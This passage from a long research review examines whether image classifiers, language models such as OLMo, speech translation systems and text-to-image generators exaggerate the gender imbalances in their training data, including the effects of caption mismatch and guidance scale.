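where θ stands for all the model's weights. If the minority is small and varies little, L₀ has little influence. A solution for L₁ alone ignores the minority, and Bachoc and colleagues call it a stereotypical predictor. A solution for L, which takes everyone into account, is a representative predictor.

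They prove that each stereotypical predictor has a representative partner close by:

distance between them ≤ 4τ / δ

Here τ is an upper limit on the slope and curvature of L₀, and δ is a lower limit on how sharply L₁ curves around its solutions. L₁ is flat at a stereotypical predictor, and its slope grows by about δ per unit of distance from there. The slope from the minority's examples is at most τ, so the two slopes balance at a distance of roughly τ/δ. The rigorous proof adds the factor of 4. The researchers also prove that reducing L reduces L₁ except very near the solutions for L₁. Training on everyone therefore improves the model for the majority along most of its path, but the minority may not benefit.

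A short distance between weights can still take a long time to cross. Suppose training reaches a stereotypical predictor and must then reduce its distance to the representative one to a fraction ε of what it was. The extra time is at least

(1/Λ) · log(1/ε)

where Λ is the greatest curvature of L. At a distance r from the solution, the slope is at most Λr, so progress slows as the model gets closer. In a one-dimensional example with a small minority and a step size of 0.01, covering 99% of the distance takes about 460 steps.

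The bound has two weaknesses as an explanation of amplification. It does not depend on the size of the minority, so it alone does not show that smaller minorities take longer to catch up. It also assumes that training passes exactly through a stereotypical predictor. Bachoc and colleagues call this an "unlucky" path, and they do not prove that ordinary training takes it.

Their experiments provide better evidence of a delay. They reduced one of the ten categories in CIFAR-10 to a fraction of its normal size and trained ResNet-18 until its overall accuracy on the training images reached 90%. They then measured how much more training the small category needed to reach the same accuracy.

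| Size of the small category, compared with the others | Extra training needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 292% |
| 10% | 164% |
| 30% | 113% |
| 80% | 0% |

In a test with pictures of cars and trucks, where cars were about 3% of the data, moving from a stereotypical predictor to its partner changed the weights by only 0.6% but took 469 passes through the data. Larger networks generally needed less extra training, and none of the networks tested at the three smaller sizes avoided the delay.

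In one experiment involving gender, Bachoc and colleagues trained a network on the Adult dataset of United States census records to predict whether people had a high income. They treated high-income women, who made up 3% of the training set, as the minority and everyone else as the majority. The network needed 416% more training to reach 90% accuracy for these women than to reach it overall. Every mistake about a high-income woman labels her as low-income, so these mistakes widen the gap in predicted income between men and women unless other errors offset them. The published figures do not separate low-income women from men, so they do not show whether the gap widened.

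The theory fits rare combinations like this one, or the blond men in CelebA. It explains less about cooking, because men are a third of the cooks, so their contribution to the loss is not negligible.

A result in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) covers more moderate imbalances, but only for the first moments of training. Suppose a shortcut agrees with the label in a share α of the examples, and let β_s and β_c be the strengths of the shortcut and the main cue. The model's loss on the exceptions rises at first, while its loss on the other examples falls, if

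β_s · (2α − 1) > β_c

If gender agrees with the label 95% of the time, it needs to be only about 1.1 times as strong a cue as the real evidence for this to happen. At 67%, gender must be three times as strong, and at 50% this cannot happen. This matches what Hall and colleagues saw early in training, when their networks did well on typical images and very badly on the exceptions.

### Does longer training help?

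Bachoc and colleagues recommend larger networks and longer training, but Subramonian and colleagues' equations suggest that longer training increases amplification in models with more parameters than training examples. Bell and Sagun's ResNet-18 fit its training images perfectly, so one might expect the same of it, but its k peaked at about 1.2 early in training and then fell to just above 1. Making the network wider also brought k close to 1. The solvable model's prediction about training time therefore seems to be wrong for at least one real network.

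Bachoc and colleagues' theory conflicts with the other two analyses partly because it concerns how well a model fits its training data, while the other two concern new data. The difference was large when Bachoc and colleagues tested XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, on the Adult dataset. As they added trees, accuracy for high-income women in the training set rose from 55% to 85%. For high-income women the model had not seen, it rose from 53% to 60% early on and then stopped improving. Most of the apparent catching up was memorization, which would not reduce amplification on new data.

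According to *Position*, the 2026 call for more research on how models develop during training, fairness research proceeds by trial and error because it has no theory that predicts a model's behavior from its training data. Of the four analyses, only Leino and colleagues' provides a formula for calculating a predicted rate from a training rate. The formula assumes independent features with bell-shaped distributions and the best possible classifier. It also requires a value for D, which nobody can measure directly from a collection of photographs.

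## Do language models exaggerate the gender patterns of their training text?

To find out whether a language model exaggerates a gender pattern, researchers have to compare its output with its training text. Most companies keep that text secret, so studies of their models have to use another baseline, such as labor statistics. But the Allen Institute for AI publishes the training text of its OLMo models, along with saved copies of the models from several stages of training.

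Gender is harder to count in text than in labeled photographs. A training collection can contain trillions of words, so researchers usually search for sentences that contain both an occupation and a gendered word, such as "he" or "daughter". This method does not check whom the gendered word refers to. "The surgeon told her that the operation had gone well" counts as a mention of a female surgeon, although "her" probably refers to the patient.

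Errors like this can make a model appear to amplify a gender gap when it doesn't. Suppose women are 20% of the surgeons in a collection, but 30% of the gendered words near "surgeon" refer to someone else, and half of those people are women. The measured share of women will then be 29% (0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 50%). A model that reproduced the true 20% would appear to have lowered women's share by nine percentage points.

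### OLMo and the Dolma corpus

In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) compared the language model OLMo 7B with its training text, Dolma. For each of 220 occupations, they retrieved 100,000 documents and counted the gendered words in sentences that mentioned the occupation. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. The most female was "homemaker", at 84.8%.

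They then had the model continue 23 openings for each occupation, such as "On a typical day, the plumber", 50 times with each of four sampling settings. They counted a response only if all its gendered words indicated the same gender. They also tested two versions of the model that had gone through post-training, which turns a model fitted to raw text into an assistant. OLMo SFT was trained on example answers, and OLMo Instruct was trained on both example answers and pairs of answers in which one was marked as better.

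| | Women's share compared with Dolma | Average distance from an even split |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma | – | 25 points |
| OLMo base model | −8.5 points | 35 points |
| OLMo SFT | +10.5 points | 21 points |
| OLMo Instruct | +27.1 points | 25 points |

The base model amplified the inequality in its training text. Men were already the majority for most occupations, so lowering women's share usually widened the gap. (The paper's formula counts any rise in women's share as amplification and any fall as "de-amplification", which gives the base model a negative score.)

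The base model seems to have leaned toward men in general rather than exaggerating each occupation's own pattern. Women's share fell in 21 of 22 sectors and rose only in cleaning, by 2.7 points. It fell by 5.6 points even in personal care and service, where women were a small majority in Dolma, so there the model reduced the inequality. Thaler and colleagues also report a strong correlation between women's shares in Dolma and in the base model's output, so the model roughly preserved the order of occupations by women's share. The COCO models that guessed "man" too often had a similar lean toward men.

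Miscounting may explain part of the fall in mostly male occupations, as in the surgeon example, but it fits personal care less well. If half of the other people mentioned near "hairdresser" were women, the count would understate women's share among hairdressers, and a faithful model would appear to raise that share.

Post-training had the opposite effect. OLMo Instruct was as far from an even split as Dolma, but women were the majority in most sectors. Women's share increased least in traditionally male work. Compared with Dolma, it was 52 points higher in the life and social sciences, but only 10 points higher in construction and 7 in installation and repair.

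Some of the change between the base model and OLMo SFT may come from differences in their prompts. The base model does not reliably follow instructions, so it was given unfinished sentences. The other two models were given requests such as "Describe a specific person who is a plumber." The rise of almost 17 points from OLMo SFT to OLMo Instruct is better evidence, because both answered the same requests. Within each model, the choice of prompt and sampling setting explained less than 3% of the variation in women's share.

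The post-training data leaned male overall, so the models could not have copied a female majority from it. In the example answers for OLMo SFT, 61% of the gendered associations with occupations were male. Women had a 52% majority in installation and repair, but OLMo SFT's share of women there was three points below Dolma's. The answer pairs for OLMo Instruct also leaned male, though the imbalance was smaller in the preferred answers (12.8%) than in the rejected ones (20.4%).

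Thaler and colleagues suggest that this difference pushed the model toward women. That could happen even though the preferred answers lean male, because training on such pairs makes the preferred answers more probable relative to the rejected ones and does not fit the model to the proportions in the preferred answers. If women appear more often in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones, the training can keep raising their share beyond its level in either set. Nobody tested this by changing the pairs and training the model again.

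### OLMo 3 across its training stages

Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, tested a newer model, OLMo 3 7B, first as a base model, then after training on example answers, after training on preferences, and after reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check. At each stage they asked it for short life stories about people in 15 occupations, without specifying a gender. Another language model then judged each character's gender. In other stories, where the researchers had specified the gender, its judgment matched theirs 90.5% of the time.

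The odds of a female character (the chance of a woman divided by the chance of a man) rose to 2.31 times the base model's after training on example answers, 2.77 times after training on preferences and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. Multiplying the odds by 3.14 raises a 50% chance to 76%, but a 1% chance to 3%. A large general shift toward women can therefore leave a heavily male occupation almost as male as before. Carpenters and mechanics remained the least likely to be women.

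These figures are better evidence for an effect of post-training as a whole than for a separate effect of each stage. The 95% confidence intervals overlap widely, from 1.72 to 3.11 after the example-answer stage and from 2.14 to 4.62 after the last stage. The base model again received a differently worded prompt, though the wording differed less than in the earlier study. The calculation also assumes that each stage multiplies the odds by the same amount in every occupation, so it cannot show whether the differences between occupations grew.

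Gadhia and colleagues used a different baseline from Thaler and colleagues. They compared the stories with United States labor statistics for 2025 and did not count genders in the base model's training text. Except in the most heavily male occupations, the characters were women more often than women's share of the workforce would suggest, and the gap widened with each training stage. The comparison shows a skew relative to the workforce, but not whether OLMo 3 exaggerates the gender patterns in its training text.

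OLMo 7B also mentioned women less often than their share of most occupations, while in a preliminary test the OLMo 3 base model made characters women more often than labor statistics would predict for nearly all of 84 occupations. The newer training text may explain this difference between the base models, but so may the prompts. Gadhia and colleagues asked OLMo 3 for a personal story covering the character's background, aspirations and challenges, and told it to fill in missing details such as gender, whereas OLMo 7B only had to continue a sentence.

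To look for the source of the shift, the researchers examined the 2.1 million example conversations used in the first stage of post-training. Female words outnumbered male ones by 7.7%, or about 52% of all gendered words, but mentions of the 15 occupations were mostly male. The researchers conclude that the surplus of female words is too small to explain the shift, and that the occupation mentions would favor a shift in the opposite direction.

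For their count, they judged the gender of people in each occupation from the users' requests. But this kind of training usually teaches a model to write the responses, which could have a different gender balance. They also did not examine the preference data from the second stage, where a small difference between preferred and rejected answers might have a large effect.

Other assistants favor female characters too. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) studied stories that ten language models wrote about 106 occupations, and found that women were the main characters in about 65% to more than 80% of them. It compared the stories with labor statistics and with people's ratings of how male or female each job seems. All ten models wrote about fewer men than either baseline would suggest, but neither baseline measures the gender patterns in their training text.

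### Speech translation

Translation allows a more direct count, because some languages mark gender in the word itself. The English sentence "I have become a student" does not indicate the speaker's gender, but in Italian a woman would say "diventata" for "become" and a man "diventato". Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, studied systems that translate spoken English into Spanish, French and Italian. They chose systems trained only on MuST-C, a public collection of speech and translations, so they could count both forms of each word in all the training data.

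For words that referred to the speaker, the masculine form made up an average of 68% to 71% of occurrences in the training data, depending on the language. The main system, a Transformer, did not copy each word's pattern, which would usually have meant choosing the more common form of that word. When it chose a feminine form, the masculine form had been more common in training 86% to 92% of the time.

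Those percentages are high partly because few of the words were mostly feminine in training. Regrouping the published counts shows that, across the three languages, the system chose the feminine form for 53% of the words that were mostly feminine in training and 42% of those that were mostly masculine, a difference of only about 11 points. The speaker's voice mattered more. The system chose the correct form for 77% to 81% of the words that should have been feminine and 91% to 94% of those that should have been masculine.

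To find out which gender the system defaults to without a voice, Conti and colleagues replaced its internal representation of the audio with zeros and compared its probabilities for the masculine and feminine forms. The average preference for the masculine was 74% to 81%, higher than in the training data. Because this is an average of probabilities, the decision rule cannot have caused the excess.

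The Transformer exaggerated the masculine default in MuST-C, but systems with another design, the Conformer, weakened it. The Conformers' average preference for the masculine was 63% to 64%, which is lower than in the training data. The comparison is not perfect, because the Transformer learned several languages together and each Conformer learned only one.

The counts also include words that do not refer to people. "Diventato", for example, agrees with any masculine noun, including *mondo* ("world"). Conti and colleagues conclude that the systems learned a general rule that masculine forms are more common, instead of memorizing the proportions for each word. Each word's own proportions in the training data had a small effect, which supports this conclusion, although a system might rely on them more when it cannot hear the speaker.

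### Sentences without gendered associations

If models only reproduced associations between particular words and genders, they should have little preference in a sentence without such words. Belem, Seshadri and colleagues (2024), in *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?*, tested 28 language models on pairs of sentences that differ only in the pronoun, such as "We appreciate that he's here" and the same sentence with "she". They measured each word's association with gender in the Pile, a public collection that several of the models had learned from. The measure is

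δ(w) = PMI(w, "she") − PMI(w, "he")

where PMI, or pointwise mutual information, is

PMI(w, g) = log [p(w, g) / (p(w) · p(g))]

Here p(w, g) is how often the word w appears within a few words of the pronoun g, and p(w) and p(g) are how often each appears overall. δ is positive for words linked to "she" and negative for words linked to "he". Belem and colleagues had ChatGPT write sentences around words with a δ close to zero, and removed any sentence that contained a strongly gendered word. They called a model neutral on a pair if it gave neither version more than 1.65 times the probability of the other.

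The models were neutral on only about 9% to 41% of the pairs. Removing more of the gendered words hardly changed the results for the shortest sentences. Belem and colleagues conclude that gendered words cannot be the only source of bias.

However, a model can fail this test without amplifying the pattern in its training text. The formula adjusts for how common "he" and "she" are overall, so if "he" is twice as common in the training text, a word with a δ of zero appears near "he" twice as often as near "she". A model that reproduced those counts would give the male version twice the probability of the female one, and would count as biased under the test.

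That cannot explain all the results, because the preferences did not always favor men. For the shortest sentences, OLMo 7B favored "she" in more pairs than it favored "he", by a margin of 48 percentage points. Another model, Mixtral, favored "he" by 52 points. In sentences about occupations, all the models favored "he" by more than 40 points, even after the researchers had removed sentences with strongly gendered words.

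Results also varied among the Pythia models, which differ in size but were all trained on the Pile. On the shortest sentences, their share of neutral pairs ranged from 12% to 31%, with no steady trend by size. Word counts in the Pile therefore did not determine how strong each model's preference was. But the test examines words one at a time, and combinations can be associated with a gender even when their parts are not, as with unloading things and being indoors in imSitu. Many of the 28 models were also trained on text other than the Pile, where the associations may differ.

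### Stories about talking animals

Animal characters have no occupation, and often their gender isn't stated, so a writer is free to choose it. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) had six language models complete 23,800 very short stories about a talking bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit. The animal says it must go to a farm, kitchen, river or store, and the model continues the story from its arrival. The researchers used software that identifies which character each pronoun refers to, so they did not have to count every gendered word nearby.

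They compared the stories with ones by 1,327 people who had completed almost the same prompt for an earlier survey. The survey used only the river, so the models' river stories are the fairest comparison.

| | No gender | Male | Female | Female share of gendered animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, river | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |
| Six models, river | 65.6% | 31.6% | 2.8% | 8% |
| Six models, all settings | 57.2% | 40.6% | 2.2% | 5% |
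| GPT-5.1, all settings | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| OLMo 3, all settings | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |

In the river stories, the models wrote fewer male animals than people did, and far fewer female ones. Finkley and colleagues suspect that developers try to avoid gender bias by training models to use "it" or repeat the animal's name. That alone would not explain why the drop was larger for female animals. If neutral wording had replaced male and female pronouns at the same rate, female animals would still be about a quarter of the gendered ones.

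The study cannot show whether the models exaggerate the gender patterns of their training text. In UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026), Walsh explained that the models are mostly proprietary, so researchers can only test them from the outside. OLMo 3's training text is public, but the team did not count animal pronouns in it. The survey respondents were readers of a data journalism site, and their stories are a baseline for human writing today, not for the models' training text.

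Walsh had earlier examined 300 popular children's books, in which cats, ducks and birds were female slightly more often than male. In the models' stories, only 7% of the cats were female and 96% of the birds had no gender. If the models had learned about animals mainly from such books, their stories would clearly differ from the training text. But they may have learned more from other writing, where an animal is usually "it".

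### Why the output differs from the text

Miscounting can produce an apparent difference of several points, but it cannot explain the changes between versions of OLMo 7B. Thaler and colleagues compared all three versions with the same counts from Dolma, so an error in those counts would move every result by the same amount and leave the 17-point rise from OLMo SFT to OLMo Instruct unchanged.

A more serious problem is that the wording of the prompt can change the gender a model chooses. *Guilt by Association* (2026) tested nine models by placing a sentence with a gendered concept before a question about a person's gender. Concepts associated with women raised the rate of female answers from 14.2% to 34.8%, even when the concept was only part of the scene and had nothing to do with the person. An occupation's overall gender ratio in the training text may therefore be the wrong comparison for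 a particular prompt. A model asked about a surgeon's hopes and struggles may draw on a different kind of writing from one asked to continue a news report. Image generators have a similar problem when prompts and training captions do not match.

The wording of a question can also create exaggeration by itself. *SPAGBias* (Su, Lou and colleagues, 2026) asked six models whether men or women were more likely to be found in each of 62 places in a city. For neutral places such as a bus stop, naming women before men often reversed the answer. The paper also reports that the models' preferences were much stronger than the real gender differences in a few heavily stereotyped places. But the question forces a single answer, so even a perfectly informed model's answers would be more one-sided than reality.

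Post-training is the best explanation for the growing share of women in stories about workers, since that share continued to rise in both OLMo studies when the prompts stayed the same. Post-training does not seem to make models favor female characters in general. OLMo 3 favored women in stories about most occupations, but it made animals male almost four times as often as female. Post-training can also preserve stereotypes. Su and colleagues found that two reward models, which score answers during post-training, favored women in kitchens and men in garages.

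Post-training cannot explain the behavior of a base model, which has not yet been post-trained. The general lean toward men in OLMo 7B and the masculine default in the Transformer translation system suggest that models learn a broad pattern and apply it too widely. A model trained on more mentions of men than women in most contexts may default to a man even where the text gives little reason to. The difference between the Transformer and the Conformers suggests that the extent of this generalization depends on the model.

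The text still strongly influences the direction of the bias. *Pythia* (2023) repeated part of several models' training after changing the gender of pronouns in the text. The largest model tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, switched from favoring the stereotyped pronoun for an occupation to favoring the opposite one. *Rewriting History* (2025) swaps pronouns only in documents that mention the occupations in the test. Experiments like these could measure amplification directly if researchers changed women's share in the text by a known amount and checked whether their share in the output changed by more.

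## Do image generators amplify, or are they compared with the wrong data?

An image generator turns a written prompt, such as "a photo of a pilot", into a picture. As with language models, most developers keep the training data secret, so many studies compare the generated pictures with labor statistics instead.

### Comparisons with labor statistics

*Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* gave 13 commercial models the same 75 gender-neutral prompts, 25 for each of three groups of jobs. Software then classified each of the 965 resulting pictures by whether it showed a man. Its labels matched a human rater's for 96.4% of a sample.

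| Jobs | Men in the US workforce | Men in the pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Male-dominated | 81.1% | 93.0% |
| Not strongly associated with a gender | 49.8% | 68.3% |
| Female-dominated | 17.0% | 22.5% |

The models exaggerated male majorities by about 12 percentage points, but in female-dominated jobs they showed slightly more men than the workforce has, which reduces the inequality. The difference in female-dominated jobs is not statistically significant, and one sentence in the paper says the models showed fewer men there, which contradicts the paper's own averages. A general lean toward men describes these results better than an exaggeration of every stereotype.

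The models also differed greatly. The paper scores each one by how much further its pictures are from an equal split than the workforce is, as a percentage. Runway's Gen-4 had the highest score, +43.8%, because it drew men in 96% of the pictures for male-dominated jobs and 4% of those for female-dominated jobs. Two Amazon models, Titan (−14.3%) and Nova Canvas (−58.5%), were closer to an equal split than the workforce. Each model drew at most 25 pictures per group of jobs, so small differences between models mean little. The paper suggests that the less biased models most likely rely on extra steps that rewrite prompts or filter pictures. If so, their scores reflect those steps as well as the trained models.

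*Newer Is Not Fairer* compared four versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, using 100 pictures for each of 20 occupations. On average, women's share of the pictures was lower than their share of the workforce by 27.1 percentage points for version 1.5, 27.6 for 2.1, 31.2 for XL and 20.4 for 3 Medium. Most of the gap came from the ten female-dominated occupations. For version 1.5, the gap in those occupations averaged 41.1 points, which implies about 13 in the male-dominated ones. For 3 Medium, the newest version, the figures were 26.0 and about 15, so it improved on version 1.5 only in the female-dominated occupations.

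Some of the workforce figures are uncertain. The 46% for cleaners is an average across janitors (about 29% women) and housekeepers (about 89%). "Scientist" covers fields from physics (about 20% women) to psychology (about 75%).

A more serious problem is that Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2024), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, found very different results for the same model, Stable Diffusion 1.5. With each of their four prompts, 100% of the nurses were women, compared with 65% in *Newer Is Not Fairer*. At least 95% of their hairdressers were women, while the later study's four versions produced only 30% to 48% women among hair stylists. The prompts were not identical, but both sets included people at work, and both studies used the same settings for prompt strength.

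The difference may come from how the papers labeled gender. Seshadri and colleagues kept only pictures with a single detected face and a confident label, and their labels matched the majority of human raters on 98% of 200 sampled images. *Newer Is Not Fairer* labeled every picture with a different program, which one author checked on 50 pictures. If that program often mistakes generated women for men, the gaps of 20 to 31 points are too large.

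Even with perfect labels, neither comparison could separate the model's contribution from the data's. The next table compares the workforce figures from *Newer Is Not Fairer* with the shares of women that Seshadri and colleagues found in Stable Diffusion's training images.

| Occupation | Women in the US workforce | Women in the training images |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 31% | 15% |
| Scientist | 48% | 33% |
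| Pilot | 9% | 30% |
| Mechanic | 4% | 18% |

Compared with the workforce, a generator that reproduced these training images exactly would seem to exaggerate the inequality among chief executives by 16 points and to reduce it among pilots by 21. This comparison can also hide amplification. When asked for "a portrait photo of a pilot", Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew women 12% of the time, which is more than their share of the workforce but 18 points less than their share of the training images. *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers need to know whether a model amplified a bias or copied it to decide whether to change the model or the data.

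### Stable Diffusion and its training images

Seshadri and colleagues could make the direct comparison because Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION, a public collection of web images with captions. For each of 62 occupations, they randomly sampled 500 images whose captions mentioned it. They then generated 500 pictures of each occupation with each of four prompts, which for mechanics were "A photo of the face of a mechanic", "A portrait photo of a mechanic", "A photo of a mechanic smiling" and "A photo of a mechanic at work".

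If G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T the percentage in the training images, their measure is

amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

Stable Diffusion 1.4 amplified the gender imbalance in its training data by 12.57 percentage points on average. An occupation that was 30% women in the training images would typically have been about 17% women in the generated images.

The formula makes no sense when the majority changes from one gender to the other, so Seshadri and colleagues left those cases out. For version 1.4, nine occupations changed majority with all four prompts. For example, women were 52.6% of the painters in the training images but an average of 17.5% of the generated ones. Their averages therefore leave out some of the largest changes.

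### Captions that mention gender

The 12.57 points come from comparing two different kinds of text. The prompts never mentioned gender, but 59.5% of the training captions did, through a word such as "woman", a pronoun or a first name. People also tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Captions stated the gender of 68% of the female mechanics in the sample but 30% of the male ones.

Let t be women's share of all the training images for an occupation, and let a and b be the fractions of captions that state the gender of women and of men. Among the images whose captions do not mention gender, women's share is

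t(1 − a) / [t(1 − a) + (1 − t)(1 − b)]

For mechanics, t is 17.6%, so the share is

(0.176 × 0.32) / (0.176 × 0.32 + 0.824 × 0.70) = 8.9%

A model that learned these captions perfectly would associate "woman mechanic" with women and plain "mechanic" with a group that is 91% men, so a prompt for a plain "mechanic" would produce a woman about 9% of the time. Compared with all the training images, the model would seem to amplify the inequality by almost nine points, even though it had reproduced the data accurately. Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew women in 1.6% of its pictures of mechanics' faces. That is 16 points below women's share of all the images, but only about seven points below their share of the images with comparable captions.

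Seshadri and colleagues corrected for the mismatch in two separate ways. In one, they dropped all captions that mentioned gender. In the other, they replaced the random captions with the 500 closest in meaning to each prompt, as measured with a language model. The second correction deals with other differences in content. For example, "president" in the random captions often meant the head of a company or a sports association, while Stable Diffusion usually drew a head of state. The closest captions mostly described heads of state too.

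| Training images used for comparison | Amplification, version 1.4 | Amplification, version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random captions | 12.57 | 12.07 |
| Random captions that do not mention gender | 8.66 | 7.97 |
| Captions closest to the prompt | 6.76 | 6.01 |
| Closest captions that do not mention gender | 4.35 | 3.59 |

Together, the corrections removed about two-thirds of the apparent amplification without any change to the model or its pictures. The remaining amplification depended on the prompt. For version 1.4, it was statistically distinguishable from zero for people at work (4.05 points) and portraits (8.72 points), but not for faces (1.11 points) or people smiling (3.06 points). Small changes in wording had large effects throughout. Women were 9% of the attorneys in portraits but 65% of those at work, compared with 29% in the training images.

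A final test removed the mismatch completely by using the training captions as prompts. Amplification fell to 0.68 points, but this figure understates the problem because more than half of the captions specified a gender, which the model drew correctly 98.4% of the time. For captions that did not mention gender, amplification was 2.05 points, which is small but statistically different from zero. Paraphrased captions gave 2.49 points, so the model was not simply reproducing memorized images.

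These corrections explain the inequality without reducing it. A person who asks for a mechanic still gets a far smaller share of women than the training collection's images of mechanics contain, and for users that may be what matters. But to judge whether training distorted the data, the fair comparison is with training images whose captions resemble the prompt. By that standard, most of the measured excess came from how people write captions, which is a property of the data.

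The uncorrected figures are still in use. Seshadri and colleagues open with the example of engineers, 25% of whom are women in the training images and 10% in the generated ones. They then show that women are also 10% of the engineers in training images whose captions do not mention gender. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey, gives the 25% and 10% as its example of amplification and does not mention the captions. The example also simplifies the results in Seshadri and colleagues' tables, where women are 20.6% of the engineers in the training images and between 0% and 10.6% of those in the generated ones, depending on the prompt and version.

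Girrbach and colleagues found that simple counts in the data predict much of Stable Diffusion's gender bias, but this does not show how much the model amplifies the bias in its data. They fitted a straight line relating women's share of the LAION-400M images to their share of the generated pictures across many social categories, and such a line can fit well at any slope. If a model doubled every category's distance from an equal split, the data would predict its output perfectly even though the model amplified every inequality.

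### How guidance works

All of these pictures also depended on a setting that users can change after training. To make the picture fit the prompt better, most diffusion models, including Stable Diffusion, use guidance. At each step from random noise to finished picture, the model makes two predictions, one with the user's prompt and one with an empty prompt, and then exaggerates the difference between them:

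guided prediction = empty prediction + w × (prompted prediction − empty prediction)

The number w is the guidance scale. At w = 1 the empty prediction cancels out, so guidance is off. Higher values give clearer pictures that match the prompt more closely but vary less. The default is 7.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 7.0 for Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3) and 4.0 for FLUX.2, a newer generator from Black Forest Labs.

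Guidance exaggerates whatever distinguishes the prompt from an empty one, and this can include gender. In terms of probability, it aims to draw each picture x in proportion to

p(x) · p(prompt | x)^w

where p(x) is the picture's probability with an empty prompt, and p(prompt | x) measures how well the prompt fits the picture. If pictures differed only in gender, Bayes' rule would turn this into a formula for the odds of drawing a woman:

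odds with guidance = empty odds × (odds without guidance / empty odds)^w

Suppose a model with guidance off draws women in 67% of its pictures of cooks, or odds of about 2 to 1, and in 50% of its pictures with an empty prompt. A guidance scale of 2 squares the odds for cooks to about 4 to 1, or 80% women, and a scale of 4 raises them to about 17 to 1, or 94%. Real pictures differ in many other ways, and generators only approximate this target, so the formula predicts the direction of the effect better than its size.

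### Separating guidance from the model

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, divide a generator's bias into two parts. Let Q(w) be a gender's share of the pictures at guidance scale w, T the share one compares it with, and r a reference scale, such as 1. Then

total bias = [Q(w) − Q(r)] + [Q(r) − T]

The first bracket is the guidance bias, and the second is the model bias. If women were 67% of the cooks in the training images, 69% in images generated without guidance and 84% in images generated with it, guidance would account for 15 of the 17 percentage points of increase and the model for the other two.

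They tested this first on colored digits, where they knew the training proportions exactly. The share of red digits ranged from 20% for one numeral to 80% for another. With guidance off, the generated shares differed from the training shares by about two percentage points. The gap widened as they increased the guidance scale, and about two-thirds of the widening occurred between the two lowest settings. In this experiment, then, most of the amplification came from guidance.

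Roos and colleagues found a similar effect with gender. They trained a model on a collection of faces in which nearly all the young people were women and nearly all the old people were men. Compared with the training data, the same trained model weakened this pattern in its pictures when guidance was weak and steps were few, and amplified it when guidance was strong.

Kim and colleagues compared low and high guidance scales in SD3 and FLUX.2, using four prompts for each of 25 occupations. They classified each occupation by its majority gender in the US workforce and checked whether stronger guidance increased that gender's share of the pictures.

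| | Male-majority occupations | Female-majority occupations |
|---|---|---|
| SD3: combinations of occupation and prompt in which the majority grew | 75.0% | 70.8% |
| SD3: average increase in those cases | 8.4 points | 5.2 points |
| FLUX.2: combinations in which the majority grew | 96.2% | 39.6% |
| FLUX.2: average increase in those cases | 18.2 points | 13.1 points |

Guidance amplified male majorities more than female ones in both models. The difference in frequency was slight for SD3, where guidance amplified the male majority in 39 of 52 combinations and the female majority in 34 of 48. It was very large for FLUX.2, where stronger guidance reduced or failed to increase the female majority in most cases.

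### Why male majorities grow more

One possible explanation is the empty prompt. Guidance pushes a picture away from what the model draws with no prompt, so it raises an occupation's share of women only if that share is higher than the empty prompt's. Kim and colleagues estimated that guidance has no effect when the share of women is 61% in SD3 or 63% in FLUX.2. Below that share, stronger guidance raises the share of men, even in an occupation that is mostly women.

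The table shows how much this matters, using the odds formula to calculate women's share at a guidance scale of 2 when an empty prompt produces images of women 50% of the time and when it does so 61% of the time.

| Women with guidance off | Empty prompt: 50% women | Empty prompt: 61% women |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 20% | 13% |
| 55% | 60% | 49% |
| 67% | 80% | 72% |

When the images generated from an empty prompt are balanced by gender, guidance increases a two-thirds majority of either gender to about 80%. When those images lean female, guidance increases a 67% male majority to 87% but a 67% female majority to only 72%, and a small female majority disappears.

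Kim and colleagues tested the explanation by shifting the internal representation of the empty prompt toward "male". The point of no effect moved to 52% women for SD3 and 50% for FLUX.2. The difference in amplification between the two sides of that point shrank from 3.8 points to 0.3 for SD3, and from 8.2 to 4.7 for FLUX.2. This is good evidence that the empty prompt causes the asymmetry in SD3, but it seems to cause less than half of it in FLUX.2.

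The empty prompt's female lean is surprising, because men usually outnumber women in web images. In LAION-400M, Girrbach and colleagues labeled 42% of the detected people as male and 35% as female. Kim and colleagues suggest that the developers of SD3 and FLUX.2 may have rebalanced the data or the training, but neither company has published enough to check this. If they did, trying to show more women overall has made guidance push harder toward men in specific occupations.

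This explanation does not cover every generator that leans toward men. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, which was trained on LAION, the point of no effect was below 50% women, so guidance should favor female majorities. If *Newer Is Not Fairer* is right that this version turns many female-dominated occupations male, something else must be the cause.

### The number of steps

The number of denoising steps also matters. When Roos and colleagues increased it for Stable Diffusion 2.1's portraits of lawyers, the share of men rose from 94.9% to 98.7%. The share kept rising even though picture quality stopped improving early on. They did not call this amplification, because they had no estimate of the share of men among lawyers in the training data that corrected for the caption mismatch.

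### Captions and guidance together

Correcting the caption mismatch changes only the baseline, while changing the guidance scale changes the pictures. Guidance's contribution to amplification is therefore real whatever the baseline.

Seshadri and colleagues kept the guidance scale at 7.5 throughout, so guidance may account for some of the 4.35 points of amplification that remained after their corrections. But even at this scale, amplification was only about two points when they used training captions that did not mention gender as prompts. A likely reason is that most captions describe clothing, activities or surroundings that already suggest a gender, which leaves guidance little to exaggerate, whereas a short prompt such as "a photo of a mechanic" leaves the gender more open.

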